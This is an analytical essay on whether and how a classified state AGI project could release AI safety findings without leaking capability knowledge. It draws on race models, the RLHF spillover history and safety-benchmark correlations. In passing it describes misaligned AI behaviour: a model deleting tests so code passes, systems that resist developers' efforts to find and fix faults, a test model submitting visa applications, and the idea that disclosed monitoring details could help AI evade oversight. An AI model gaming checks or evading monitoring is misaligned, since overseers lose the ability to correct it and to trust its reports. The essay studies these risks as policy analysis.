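# Releasing Safety Findings from a Classified AGI Project While Withholding Capabilities

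## What a classified AGI project would know and who might receive it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. A classified AGI project is a state-run or state-controlled effort to build such a system under state secrecy laws. Some proposals for such a project would require the state to keep secret how to build powerful systems but release what it learns about making them safe, whether to the public, to chosen scientists or to other governments. Someone would then have to review a steady flow of secret results and decide, for each one, whether to release it and to whom.

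### What the project would know

An AGI system could, for example, prepare a company's accounts and then plan a chemistry experiment without being rebuilt. Engineers train such systems rather than writing them line by line. During training, a program adjusts billions of numbers, called model weights, until the system does well on examples and exercises. The weights fit in a file, and a thief who copies the file onto suitable hardware can run the model without repeating the training.

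Training methods are procedures for making that adjustment. One common method gives a model math problems with known answers and strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Most training methods are capability knowledge, meaning knowledge that helps someone build a more powerful AI system or build one sooner. A clear example is a method that reaches the same performance with half the computing power.

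Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. If a programmer asks a model to get a failing program through its tests, an aligned model repairs the program, while a misaligned one may delete the tests. Developers use safety evaluations to look for such behaviour and for dangerous abilities. For example, testers might place a model in a sealed-off copy of a company network and see whether it can break into the payroll server. A safety finding is any result about how an AI system fails or how its developers can keep it from failing. But the training that stops a model from deleting tests probably also makes it a more useful programmer. Capability spillover, the help that a published safety finding gives to people building more capable systems, is the main reason release is hard.

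*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers a scenario in which the US government brings AGI development under its direct control. Under its proposal, technical teams would report at regular intervals (such as every quarter), whenever a model showed an ability on a prepared list, and each time "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) grew by a set factor. The last trigger comes from company practice, where the factor in 2025 was two at OpenAI, four at Anthropic and six at Google DeepMind. A project that raised its effective compute 64-fold would test and report six times under OpenAI's rule, three times under Anthropic's and twice under Google DeepMind's. The reports would go to the project's leadership, its internal audit team and its risk monitors, all of whom are inside the project or the executive branch.

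The project's most valuable finding might be how hard alignment is. Researchers disagree about this, and Hastings-Woodhouse makes finding out a first priority. Deception that persisted through every attempted fix would suggest that the problem is hard, while a fix that kept working as models grew would suggest that it is easier. If only a secret project had the largest models, it would also have the best evidence, and everyone else would be setting policy without it. The project could say that alignment looks hard without helping a rival to build a system, though the statement might reveal something about how far the project had got.

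### How secrecy works in practice

US rules set three levels of classification, according to the harm that disclosure could be expected to do to national security: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. An original classification authority, an official empowered to classify information for the first time, chooses the level. Most staff only look up the level in a classification guide, which lists a programme's items of information with the level of each and the reason for it. Nuclear weapons information, by contrast, falls into a legal category called Restricted Data and is classified from its creation, without anyone's decision.

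A clearance is the government's finding, after a background investigation, that it can trust a person with material up to a given level. To see a particular item at that level, the holder must also have a need to know, meaning that their current work requires it. Programmes also divide their most sensitive work into compartments, each with its own list of admitted people. In an AGI project, an electrical engineer and an alignment researcher might both hold Top Secret clearances. The engineer, who keeps the data centre powered, would still have no access to the weights, and the researcher might never see the building plans.

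Governments designed these barriers to stop spies, but they also impede colleagues. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a separate team for each line of alignment research. The teams would meet regularly to compare results and merge if one direction looked promising. If each line were its own compartment, the teams would need permission for every such meeting. A project can therefore have trouble releasing findings even to its own teams, before any outsider asks for them.

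Findings from a classified project are also secret by default. A scientist there may publish even a harmless finding only after a release authority, the person or body that can approve the publication or sharing of a finding, has said yes. At a private laboratory, a scientist may publish if the employer agrees after weighing the commercial cost.

### The grid of findings and recipients

"Safety findings" is too broad a category for a single rule. Evaluation results record what a model could or would do under test. Alignment methods are techniques for changing its behaviour. Studies of a model's internals link patterns of activity inside it to its behaviour, and might yield, for instance, a warning signal for deception. Incident lessons are accounts of what went wrong and what would have prevented it. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes a possible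 recent example, in which an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated next step, such as further training or wider use.

The possible recipients differ just as much. Cleared advisers are scientists who are allowed to see secrets but do not work for the programme. Domestic scientists, as the term is used here, have no clearance and work at universities or companies. The other possible recipients are allied governments, rival states and the public. The grid below shows what each recipient could do with each kind of finding.

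| Finding | Cleared advisers | Domestic scientists | Allies | Rival states | The public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation results | Check that the tests were sound | Repeat the tests on commercial models | Decide whether to rely on the system | Adopt the tests; gauge the project's lead | Judge whether the work should go on |
| Alignment methods | Look for cases where the method fails | Improve it and apply it elsewhere | Fit it to their own systems | Make their own systems safer, and perhaps more capable | Gain indirectly, from safer products |
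| Studies of a model's internals | Test the interpretation against the model itself | Try the analysis on models they can open up | Add the warning signals to their own checks | Improve their monitoring; infer features of the design | Little direct use |
| Incident lessons | Ask whether the project removed the cause | Search their own models for the fault | Protect networks they share with the project | Avoid the accident, or learn to provoke it | Learn that it happened |
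| Safety cases | Attack the argument step by step | Reuse its structure | Decide on joint use | Test claims of restraint | See the grounds for a decision |

The columns overlap because information released to one group can reach another. Rival states can read anything uncleared scientists publish on the day it appears, so releasing findings to domestic scientists in practice releases them to everyone, unless the scientists accept restrictions that make them more like cleared advisers. An ally can pass material on, deliberately or carelessly. Officials can reconsider a refusal later but cannot undo a release, which pushes them towards refusal even where the expected benefit of release is large.

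A cell doesn't always need a yes or a no, because an incident lesson can be released as a one-line warning, a description of the fault and its remedy, or the full record of what the model did, with the prompts and the code. A rival could learn from the warning that a certain kind of test environment leaks. The full record might also show what the model could do and how the project trained it.

Sharing alignment methods with rival states is probably the most contested case. Hastings-Woodhouse holds that powerful, uncontrolled AI could threaten all of humanity, whether an American or a foreign laboratory builds it. On that view, a method that keeps a rival's system under control also protects the country that shares it. But the same method may fix the fault that had kept the rival from using its system at all.

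### Where matters stand in December 2026

No state-run project to build AGI is publicly known as of December 2026. This claim rests mainly on American reporting and is less certain for China and Europe. A government could also be hiding such a project, as the United States hid the Manhattan Project from most of Congress.

In its 2024 report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Hastings-Woodhouse). The Commission has no power to start one. Its wording is about speed and possession, so someone would still have to decide what such a project should share with outsiders.

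The leading American laboratories are still privately owned. One argument for changing this is the risk of theft. A study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, found that companies may be unable to protect model weights from determined states without government help. The government might use the Defense Production Act, which empowers the president to compel companies to accept defence contracts and to control the distribution of materials, services and facilities. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the government could use the act to reserve the necessary computing power for its own project, which would shut private firms out of frontier training without nationalising them. She adds that people disagree about whether this is feasible, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

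So far, the government has bought and reviewed AI systems and coordinated with industry. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) records May 2026 agreements with eight AI companies to deploy their systems on the Pentagon's classified networks. Deploying commercial models this way falls short of a state building its own. The Commerce Department manages voluntary reviews of new models, which officials have already used for top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026). *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) summarises a June 2026 executive order that tells agencies to work with industry on secure deployment.

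The Genesis Mission, which President Trump ordered in November 2025, joins federal data and supercomputers with companies and universities to use AI for scientific discovery in fields such as nuclear energy and new materials. It could be mistaken for an AGI project at a glance. Officials have compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's, and *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, puts the federal commitment at more than $5 billion. Universities lead 168 of its first 278 projects, which the Energy Department announced in July 2026.

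The other is that the administration now calls AI "super intelligence" (SI). The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reports that the Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office in November and kept the existing programmes. Marine Corps guidance uses the new term for the same technologies as the old one. An official document about super intelligence may therefore be about ordinary software.

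The same goes for the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October 2026. It is a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* notes that it will not function as an AI research laboratory. It follows a voluntary accord that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed in September. The companies promise internal evaluations, audits by an outside firm and reviews by their own boards, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

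The force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that this began 120 days of work, ending on 12 February 2027. At that meeting, the members commissioned a risk report from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology, covering cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". They also agreed to set up a system for laboratories to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's refusals). They discussed no new laws or rules, according to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. Stan reports that Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, will build the warning system, and that the force's leaders have told companies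 they will not tolerate late notification.

That system would give the government many incident lessons from private laboratories. The government would then face a smaller version of the release problem, even if it had built nothing itself, because a warning from one company may be exactly what the others need but may also expose the first company's methods.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) describes the latest dated commitments, which come from a meeting on 3 December. By the end of the year, the companies are to form internal teams, hire external auditors and publicly announce a process for monitoring the alignment of their models. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for internal controls, and they aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by then. None of these commitments requires a company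 to publish its auditor's findings.

The Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee is also due to report to Congress on 31 January. A December 2025 law created the committee to study where AI is heading, what risks it brings and what adversaries are doing, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). Either this report or the task force's recommendations could revive the Commission's proposal. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive vary widely, but some of the experts in Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026) think superintelligent AI, which would exceed people rather than match them, could come as early as 2027. If they are right, a government that started a project now would have little time to work out a release policy afterwards.

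The sections below take the decisions in such a policy in order. The state first has to decide whether to release safety findings at all. If it decides to, it must separate safety knowledge from capability knowledge, which the designers of an American cipher failed to do in the 1970s. It must then write rules for separating them and choose who applies those rules. It can release the findings through scientists' papers, incident lessons, cleared advisers and direct exchange with rivals. Outsiders then need some reason to believe a partial disclosure, which shows some of what the project knows and withholds the rest. Finally, the project needs a binding duty to publish, because its leaders may prefer silence once they have something to hide.

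## Deciding whether to release safety findings at all

A state that builds AGI in secret could also keep its safety findings secret. The main reasons to release them are that outsiders may catch the project's errors, more people could work on alignment, and rivals could use the findings to prevent an accident that might harm everyone. But a released method may also help rivals catch up, leaving the project less time to work on safety, and a rival that feels safer may take bigger risks. Several mathematical models of technology races bear on which effects are larger, but their results depend on their assumptions.

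### Errors inside a small group

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, argues for releasing safety findings in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He expects that the first company to build AGI will bring in the White House and hide the system for months while using it to automate further research. Only a few dozen people would then check whether the system was aligned. A similarly small group of executives and officials would read their reports and choose which warnings to act on. Officials would hesitate to consult outside experts because each one might leak information.

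He worries most about a system that tries to stop its developers from noticing and fixing a fault. Most alignment failures don't involve this, but he expects hurried, automated development to produce at least a few that do. Once the system is more capable than its overseers and has wide permissions, one such failure could be catastrophic.

The staff might, for example, propose retraining the system so they could monitor its reasoning. This would take a lot of time and money and make the system weaker, and it might not work. Leaders who are racing a rival have an obvious motive to refuse, and nobody outside the project would know the question had come up.

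Kokotajlo estimates that openness would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking safety arguments, looking for misalignment and improving alignment methods. He gives no calculation, but the range is plausible if it counts people, since he would give at least 10,000 outside researchers access to the models. Counting people probably overstates the gain, because outsiders would start out knowing less about the system.

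The risk of accidents at rival projects is an argument for releasing safety findings even if the project itself makes no mistakes. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 count of 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. A secret project can't force those people to be careful, but it could make it easier for them by publishing methods that work.

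### Kokotajlo's compromise

Kokotajlo used to think openness was bad, because announcing milestones would make rivals race harder and someone who cut corners would win. He now thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway. He also expects the Chinese government to find out what is happening even if the American public does not, just as Soviet spies learned of the Manhattan Project.

He still would not publish everything. Under the compromise he now prefers, the public would know what the latest systems can do and could criticise the people making the hard decisions. Scientists could do alignment research on the latest models and look for flaws in the safety case. The weights would stay secret to keep them from terrorists.

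He wrote his proposals for companies. Once a model reached set benchmark scores, its developer would post its best internal results on a public leaderboard. Outside researchers would get monitored access to every model in internal use. The developer would also keep a public safety case up to date, and employees could criticise it online without asking permission. Employees of a classified project would need an exemption from prepublication review to do this, because it requires people with access to secrets to submit their writing for approval.

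Kokotajlo concedes that bad actors would learn some things sooner. He thinks project leaders will exaggerate this harm, since China's spies will already know most of what a safety case contains and the rest won't help China race faster. His reasoning is convincing for evaluation results and safety arguments but weaker for alignment methods that are also training methods, because a spy's report that a method exists is much less useful than a paper explaining how to use it. Kokotajlo says he is more confident in his diagnosis than in any particular set of policies.

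He also hopes that openness would stop a tiny group from using AGI to seize power. A reader commenting on a repost of *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* replied that power would go to whoever set the system's goals, whether or not the public knew. The reader expected the government to take control if the developers went public. This objection does not address the argument about errors, which matters more for safety findings.

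### Opening all the research

The AI Futures Project has since gone further with Plan A (Axios, *First look*, July 2026), which relies on a deal between the United States and China to delay superintelligence to 2040. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox in an interview that its first principle was buying time and its second was "total research transparency". The group's *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* would make almost all algorithmic secrets, experiments and training runs visible. Outsiders could run experiments as well as read about them, but neither they nor the companies' researchers could see the weights directly.

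An evaluator at METR, an organisation that assesses AI companies' models from outside, gives direct evidence on the blog Planned Obsolescence that secrecy slows safety analysis. For a report on the risk of losing control of AI systems at four companies, METR had to justify each question in advance by its link to misalignment, so it could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail. For months, only a small group within METR could discuss all the answers. When the evaluators could talk to a wider range of peers, new considerations came up at once. This is one evaluator's account, but a classified project would probably impose tighter limits than these companies did.

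The same evaluator admits that total transparency would wipe out very valuable intellectual property and give up much of the American lead over China, and expects that governments will more likely have to settle for outside auditing. The plan also depends on the deal with China, because a state that opened its research alone would give its rivals the same help without getting any restraint in return. If both sides opened their research, little would be left to classify except the weights.

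### Keeping the lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, argues for locking research down in the chapter *Lock Down the Labs* of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He wants to protect both the weights and the "algorithmic secrets", the technical breakthroughs needed to build AGI. He estimates that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result to about a third each year. Two years of such progress is equivalent to having about ten times as much computing power, and four years to about a hundred times as much. He thinks American laboratories could have a lead of that size if they stopped leaking their secrets.

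He also thinks the lead makes safety possible. A lead of one to two years would give the United States a reasonable margin to get safety right, while a lead of one to two months would force it to race through the most dangerous period with no margin. He therefore wants data centres cut off from outside networks, intensive vetting and rigid barriers between teams. Because he thinks a lead is worth nothing if rivals can steal it, he would accept these measures even if they slowed American research by 10%.

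Aschenbrenner is writing about capability knowledge. His argument counts against releasing a safety finding only to the extent that the finding has capability spillover.

Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo agree that secrets are leaking now but disagree about whether a state could stop it. Aschenbrenner thinks that only dozens of people need the key details of any one breakthrough, so a state could vet and monitor them. RAND argues that such insights are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's expertise, which makes them far harder to contain than model weights. If RAND is right, withholding a finding gains less time than Aschenbrenner hopes.

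They also disagree about what a project would do with its lead. Aschenbrenner expects the lead to allow more time for safety work, while Kokotajlo expects leaders to use it to build more powerful systems. Tight security could also use up part of the lead. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* claims that protection against state spies would slow safety research a lot. Aschenbrenner's case for urgency also depends on AGI being close, and Kannegieter (2024) questions the assumptions behind that forecast in *AI Timelines and National Security*.

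### Race models and what they assume

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model several teams racing to build the first AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's system then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise.

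A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team picks the safety level that is best for it, given what the others do.

If no team knows any capability, even its own, each team chooses a safety level of *µ*/(*en*), capped at 1, where *n* is the number of teams, *e* is the enmity between them, and *µ* is how much skill matters relative to cutting corners. Safety therefore falls with more teams or more enmity and rises when skill matters more. If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), also capped at 1, so weak teams take the largest risks. If all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*, so close races are the most dangerous.

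The table puts numbers into these formulas for two teams.

| Setting | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| High enmity, skill matters a lot (*e* = 1, *µ* = 2) | 0% risk of disaster | 33% | 42% |
| Lower enmity, skill matters little (*e* = 0.5, *µ* = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Going from private to public knowledge raises the risk from 33% to 42% between bitter rivals but lowers it from 78% to 67% in the milder case, so the claim in the paper's abstract that more information increases the risk is too broad.

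The model also assumes that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) instead makes the chance of winning depend on a number *m*, the race's "decisiveness". A state whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's has a 52% chance of winning when *m* is 1, 65% when *m* is 6 and 88% when *m* is 20. In the paper's main simulation, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge until *m* reaches about 6. Above that, it is more dangerous, because two states that learn that their capabilities are close will drop precautions to gain a small advantage.

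One historical example is the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders boasted about their missiles without offering proof, and the United States, believing it was behind, built its own quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Credible information about Soviet capabilities might have prevented this buildup.

These two models deal with information about capability, so they apply to a safety finding only if it reveals how advanced the project is. An evaluation result usually does, while a general method for detecting deception may not. In the basic version of both models, only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also try a version in which the loser's tests are dangerous too, which probably fits AI better, and find that both states then invest less in safety. This strengthens the case for giving safety methods to whoever is behind.

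In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) ask what happens when the technology itself becomes safer. In their model, two states start with some knowledge of the technology and have a fixed chance of learning more in each round. Each state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. Deploying the most powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning but is more likely to cause a disaster that harms both. A state that reaches the top level of knowledge can deploy safely, so waiting can be worthwhile. The model assumes that a disaster is always worse than losing.

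A safety improvement lowers the risk of each deployment but may also persuade a state to deploy when it would otherwise have held back, an effect called risk compensation. In one of the draft's examples, one state is ahead and enmity is fairly low, at 0.3. If the most powerful version has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster, both states wait, and they deploy only the weaker version if they draw level. If the chance is below about 17%, both deploy the most powerful version at every stage.

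Suppose a shared safety finding cuts this chance from 22% to 16%. With the draft's settings, the overall probability that the race ends in disaster rises from about 4% to 17%. Even a cut to 5% would leave the overall risk slightly higher than it was before the finding.

At an enmity of 0.6, the same cut from 22% to 16% lowers the overall risk from about 24% to 17%. Both states were already deploying their most powerful versions, so the finding reduced the danger without changing either state's decision. Better safety knowledge therefore increases the overall risk only where fear of an accident had been restraining someone. If rivals are already racing as hard as they can, as Kokotajlo believes, that fear isn't restraining them. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes withhold small safety advances until they add up to a large reduction in risk.

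Their model also only partly supports Aschenbrenner's view that a longer lead is safer. When enmity is high and the state behind still has a decent chance of winning, that state gambles, and the overall risk falls if it catches up. When enmity is moderate, or the state behind is too weak to win, catching up raises the risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental support for the gambling, since participants who fell behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. They were playing a simplified game, though, and a government might behave differently.

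A leader could also offer its findings conditionally. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the lagging state gives up one kind of technology in exchange for other discoveries.

### A break-even example

Suppose a secret project is ahead of one rival and has found a training method that makes AGI systems less likely to escape control. Releasing the method would lower the rival's chance of causing a catastrophe that harms everyone from 10% to 6%. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

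Releasing the method would remove 4 percentage points of catastrophe risk, but the method also makes models more capable and would bring the rival forward by some weeks. The project had planned to spend its lead on safety tests, and each week it loses adds 0.5 percentage points to the chance that its own system causes a catastrophe. Release therefore lowers overall risk only if it brings the rival forward by less than 4 ÷ 0.5 = 8 weeks. At 3 weeks, release adds 1.5 points of risk and removes 4, so it is worthwhile. At 12 weeks, it adds 6 points, and the project should keep the method secret.

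The break-even point moves a long way when the assumptions change.

| Assumption | Risk removed by release | Risk added per lost week | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example as given | 4 points | 0.5 points | 8 weeks |
| Outsiders also find a flaw in the project's own system, worth 1 point | 5 points | 0.5 points | 10 weeks |
| The project would spend only half its lead on safety | 4 points | 0.25 points | 16 weeks |
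| The rival has a 1 in 2 chance of deploying, with or without the method | 2 points | 0.5 points | 4 weeks |
| The method raises the rival's chance of deploying from 1 in 2 to 2 in 3 | 1 point | 0.5 points | 2 weeks |
| The method raises it from 1 in 2 to 5 in 6 | 0 points | 0.5 points | Release never pays |

The last two rows show risk compensation. A rival with a 1 in 2 chance of deploying a system that is 10% likely to cause a catastrophe creates an overall risk of 5%. If the method cuts the 10% to 6% but raises the chance of deployment to 5 in 6, the project has lost part of its lead without reducing the overall risk, which is still 5%.

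Kokotajlo's and Aschenbrenner's disagreements also affect this calculation. If leaders would use the lead to build more powerful systems, as Kokotajlo expects, losing a week of it adds little risk, and release is worthwhile even when the spillover is large. If the rival's spies would soon get the same training insight elsewhere, release shortens the lead by fewer weeks. A government that considers the rival's victory harmful even without an accident should include that harm when it weighs each lost week, which lowers the break-even point. The project could estimate some of these quantities from its own plans and tests, but the number of weeks lost depends on how much capability knowledge the finding contains.

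## Sorting findings into safety knowledge and capability knowledge

Researchers' intentions are a poor guide to how much capability knowledge a safety finding contains, because some work that began as alignment research has made AI systems much more useful. Researchers have tried to measure the overlap between safety and capabilities by checking whether safety scores rise as models become more capable, and whether a safety method changes a model's general performance. Neither check measures how much time a published finding would save a rival, so a reviewer also has to ask what outsiders already know and whether they could learn the safety lesson without seeing the method.

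### How different findings spill over

Training from human feedback is the best-known alignment method that also advanced capability. People compare pairs of answers from a model, and a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Developers then train the first model to give answers that the second one rates highly. Alignment researchers worked on this method because nobody can write a formula for everything people want from an answer. OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT, which had an estimated 100 million monthly users about two months after its launch in November 2022.

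*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) argues that this kind of spillover is predictable. People who rate summaries, answers and computer code prefer the work of smarter models, so training a model on their ratings partly trains it to be smarter.

People still disagree about how much reinforcement learning from human feedback sped up AI. Defenders of the early research argue that companies would have adopted the method eventually, that training on well-written dialogues would have worked nearly as well, and that researchers needed a basic method before they could study how it fails. Critics reply that earlier chatbots were too hard to control to sell, and that ChatGPT's success drew billions of dollars into AI. A reviewer in 2017 would have struggled to foresee this. Many machine-learning researchers had thought that training on something as expensive as human judgement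 was impractical, so the reviewer could easily have considered the finding harmless.

Studies of a model's internals have informed new designs. Most language models use attention, a mechanism that compares each word with the words before it, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. State space models need less computation on long texts because they carry forward a running summary, but they used to be worse at language. Researchers at Anthropic found parts of attention models, called induction heads, that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy the word that followed it.

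*Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022) describes how another team used this finding. Its test gives a model a string of symbols with a marker partway through. When the marker appears again at the end, the model has to recall the symbol that followed it the first time. Small attention models scored 100%, while two existing kinds of state space model scored 36% and 7%. The team then designed a new layer that also scored 100% and narrowed the gap with attention models on real text. Sceptics pointed out at the time that few ideas of this kind had survived in the largest models.

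A more recent example is *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team and its academic partners. Attention models often direct much of their attention to the first word of a text, whatever it is. The paper compared more than 30 variants of a small gate that can turn down the output of each attention component. The best kind of gate cut the first word's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%. In a model with 15 billion parameters, the gate also raised the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 58.8 to 60.8 and added less than 2% to the running time. Although this was not safety research and the gate did not come from a study of attention to the first word, the same experiments explained a model's behaviour and improved its performance, so a reviewer can't assume that a study of internals is harmless.

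An evaluation report might include a score, the questions and the steps the testers took to bring out an ability. The score may reveal how far ahead the project is, but the steps are usually more sensitive. A model that fails a dangerous task when someone simply asks may succeed with better instructions and tools, and readers could use a full account of the testers' method to get the same result. Details of monitoring can likewise help people or AI systems evade it.

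### Measuring the overlap

Hendrycks and Mazeika call spillover a "capabilities externality" and suggest measuring it by testing how much a new safety method changes general performance, as well as how much it improves safety. Their example is anomaly detection, or spotting inputs unlike anything in the training data. More accurate image models tend to be better at it, but some methods improve detection while leaving accuracy about the same. Those methods have little spillover by this measure.

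The same approach can divide a broad goal such as truthfulness. A model can become more truthful by getting more facts right, by better judging how likely it is to be right, or by asserting only what it believes. Getting more facts right is a gain in capability, so Hendrycks and Mazeika advise safety researchers to work on the other two.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether common safety tests measure anything different from general ability. They combined the results of 12 general tests on 26 chat models into one capability score by putting the results on a common scale and finding the weighted sum that varied most between the models. The score captured about 71% of the variation between the models. It ranged from −7.56 for a very small model to 4.85 for one of the strongest.

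They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety score, and calculated how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, 0% that they are unrelated, and −100% that one is the reverse of the other. They counted anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the general tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. The table gives some of the results. A higher safety score always means a safer model.

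| Safety measure | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | The model answers questions about long passages correctly | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | It recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Its answers in a conversation suit human preferences | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats groups alike when making decisions | 33.2% |
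| Calibration error | Its stated confidence matches how often it is right | 20.1% (with accuracy) |
| Human-written jailbreaks | It refuses harmful requests in disguise | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| Biosecurity | It lacks knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon | −87.5% |

The main results cover 22 safety measures for language models, and 10 of them have correlations with general ability above 40%. This fits the paper's conclusion that around half of the tests largely track general ability. The models are now more than two years old, so a project would have to recalculate the correlations before relying on them.

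The choice of formula can also change the result. The Brier score, a common measure of how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, averages the squared gap between the probability a model gives and what turns out to be true, so lower is better. A model that is right 90% of the time and always gives 90% scores 0.09. One that is right 60% of the time and always gives 60% scores 0.24, although its confidence matches its accuracy just as well. A model that is right 90% of the time but always gives 70% scores 0.13, which is still better than the weaker model's score even though its confidence is too low. Ren and colleagues found a 95.5% correlation between accuracy and good Brier scores. When they removed the part of the formula that rewards accuracy, the correlation fell to the 20.1% in the table.

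Reviewers can use these correlations to spot capability gains labelled as safety gains. If a project team's main evidence that a new method makes models safer is a better TruthfulQA score, the reviewer should suspect that the method only makes models more capable.

Ren and colleagues measured whether stronger models get better safety scores. Their results are less useful for deciding whether to release a finding, because a reviewer needs to know whether the finding would help someone build a stronger model. ETHICS scores rise with capability, but publishing a list of moral questions would hardly help anyone do that. Sycophancy gets worse with capability, yet a cure for it could still contain a valuable training method. The direct comparison that Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend is closer to what a reviewer needs, although it can miss untested abilities and time that the finding would save.

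### Findings from automated alignment research

Some of the newest alignment findings come from AI systems that do the research themselves. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes an experiment on ten failures, including deception and sycophancy. For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed methods and used each method to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. The agents then saw the scores and tried again, for up to 48 hours. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved results on a safety test the agents had never seen.

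Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly lowered a model's scores in general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions. This rule catches methods that make a model safer by making it useless, but a release authority would worry more about methods that raise those scores. Across the ten methods the study reports, general knowledge scores stayed level or rose in eight cases and mathematics scores in seven, while instruction-following scores fell in all ten, by 9.5 to 12 points for five failures. These results show no sign of a large hidden gain in capability.

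Small gains would be hard to detect, though. Each test had only 200 or 300 questions, so a method could lose up to about 11 to 13 points and still pass, and a gain of about the same size could go unnoticed. To distinguish two scores three points apart by the same statistical rule, a project whose model got half the questions right would need about 4,300 questions per test, which a state project could easily run.

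The individual fixes look like the safest part of the work to release. For sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods trained a model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a technique other researchers had already published.

The software that runs the agents is harder to sort. It gives them a shared survey of the literature, a forum for comparing results and an evaluator that scores each attempt. Someone could replace the safety tests with programming tests and perhaps use the same software to search for ways to make models more capable. Running an agent cost about $4 an hour, while the human researchers in the study earned $150 an hour. Anthropic released the software anyway, so that other developers could use it to align their models.

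*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) had already made a similar release in March, an agent that fixes safety failures in language models. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) followed in April with work on supervising models that are smarter than people. A secret project would now gain less by hiding a similar tool, though these releases don't prove that publication was harmless.

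A final experiment has clearer strategic value. Chen and colleagues gave an early version of Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training, to a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had raised the early version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The best solution used only about 2,400 training examples. If a rival had a powerful model that was too unreliable to use, a method that needs so little data could help the rival deploy it sooner, even if it taught the model nothing new about science or programming.

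### Whether to separate the two at all

Some researchers argue against treating safety and capability as separate kinds of research, because controlling a powerful system and improving it require much the same understanding of how it works. They think a laboratory should judge every team first by whether its results make AGI more likely to go well, rather than have a separate safety team. If they are right, a project that releases only pure safety findings may have little of value to release.

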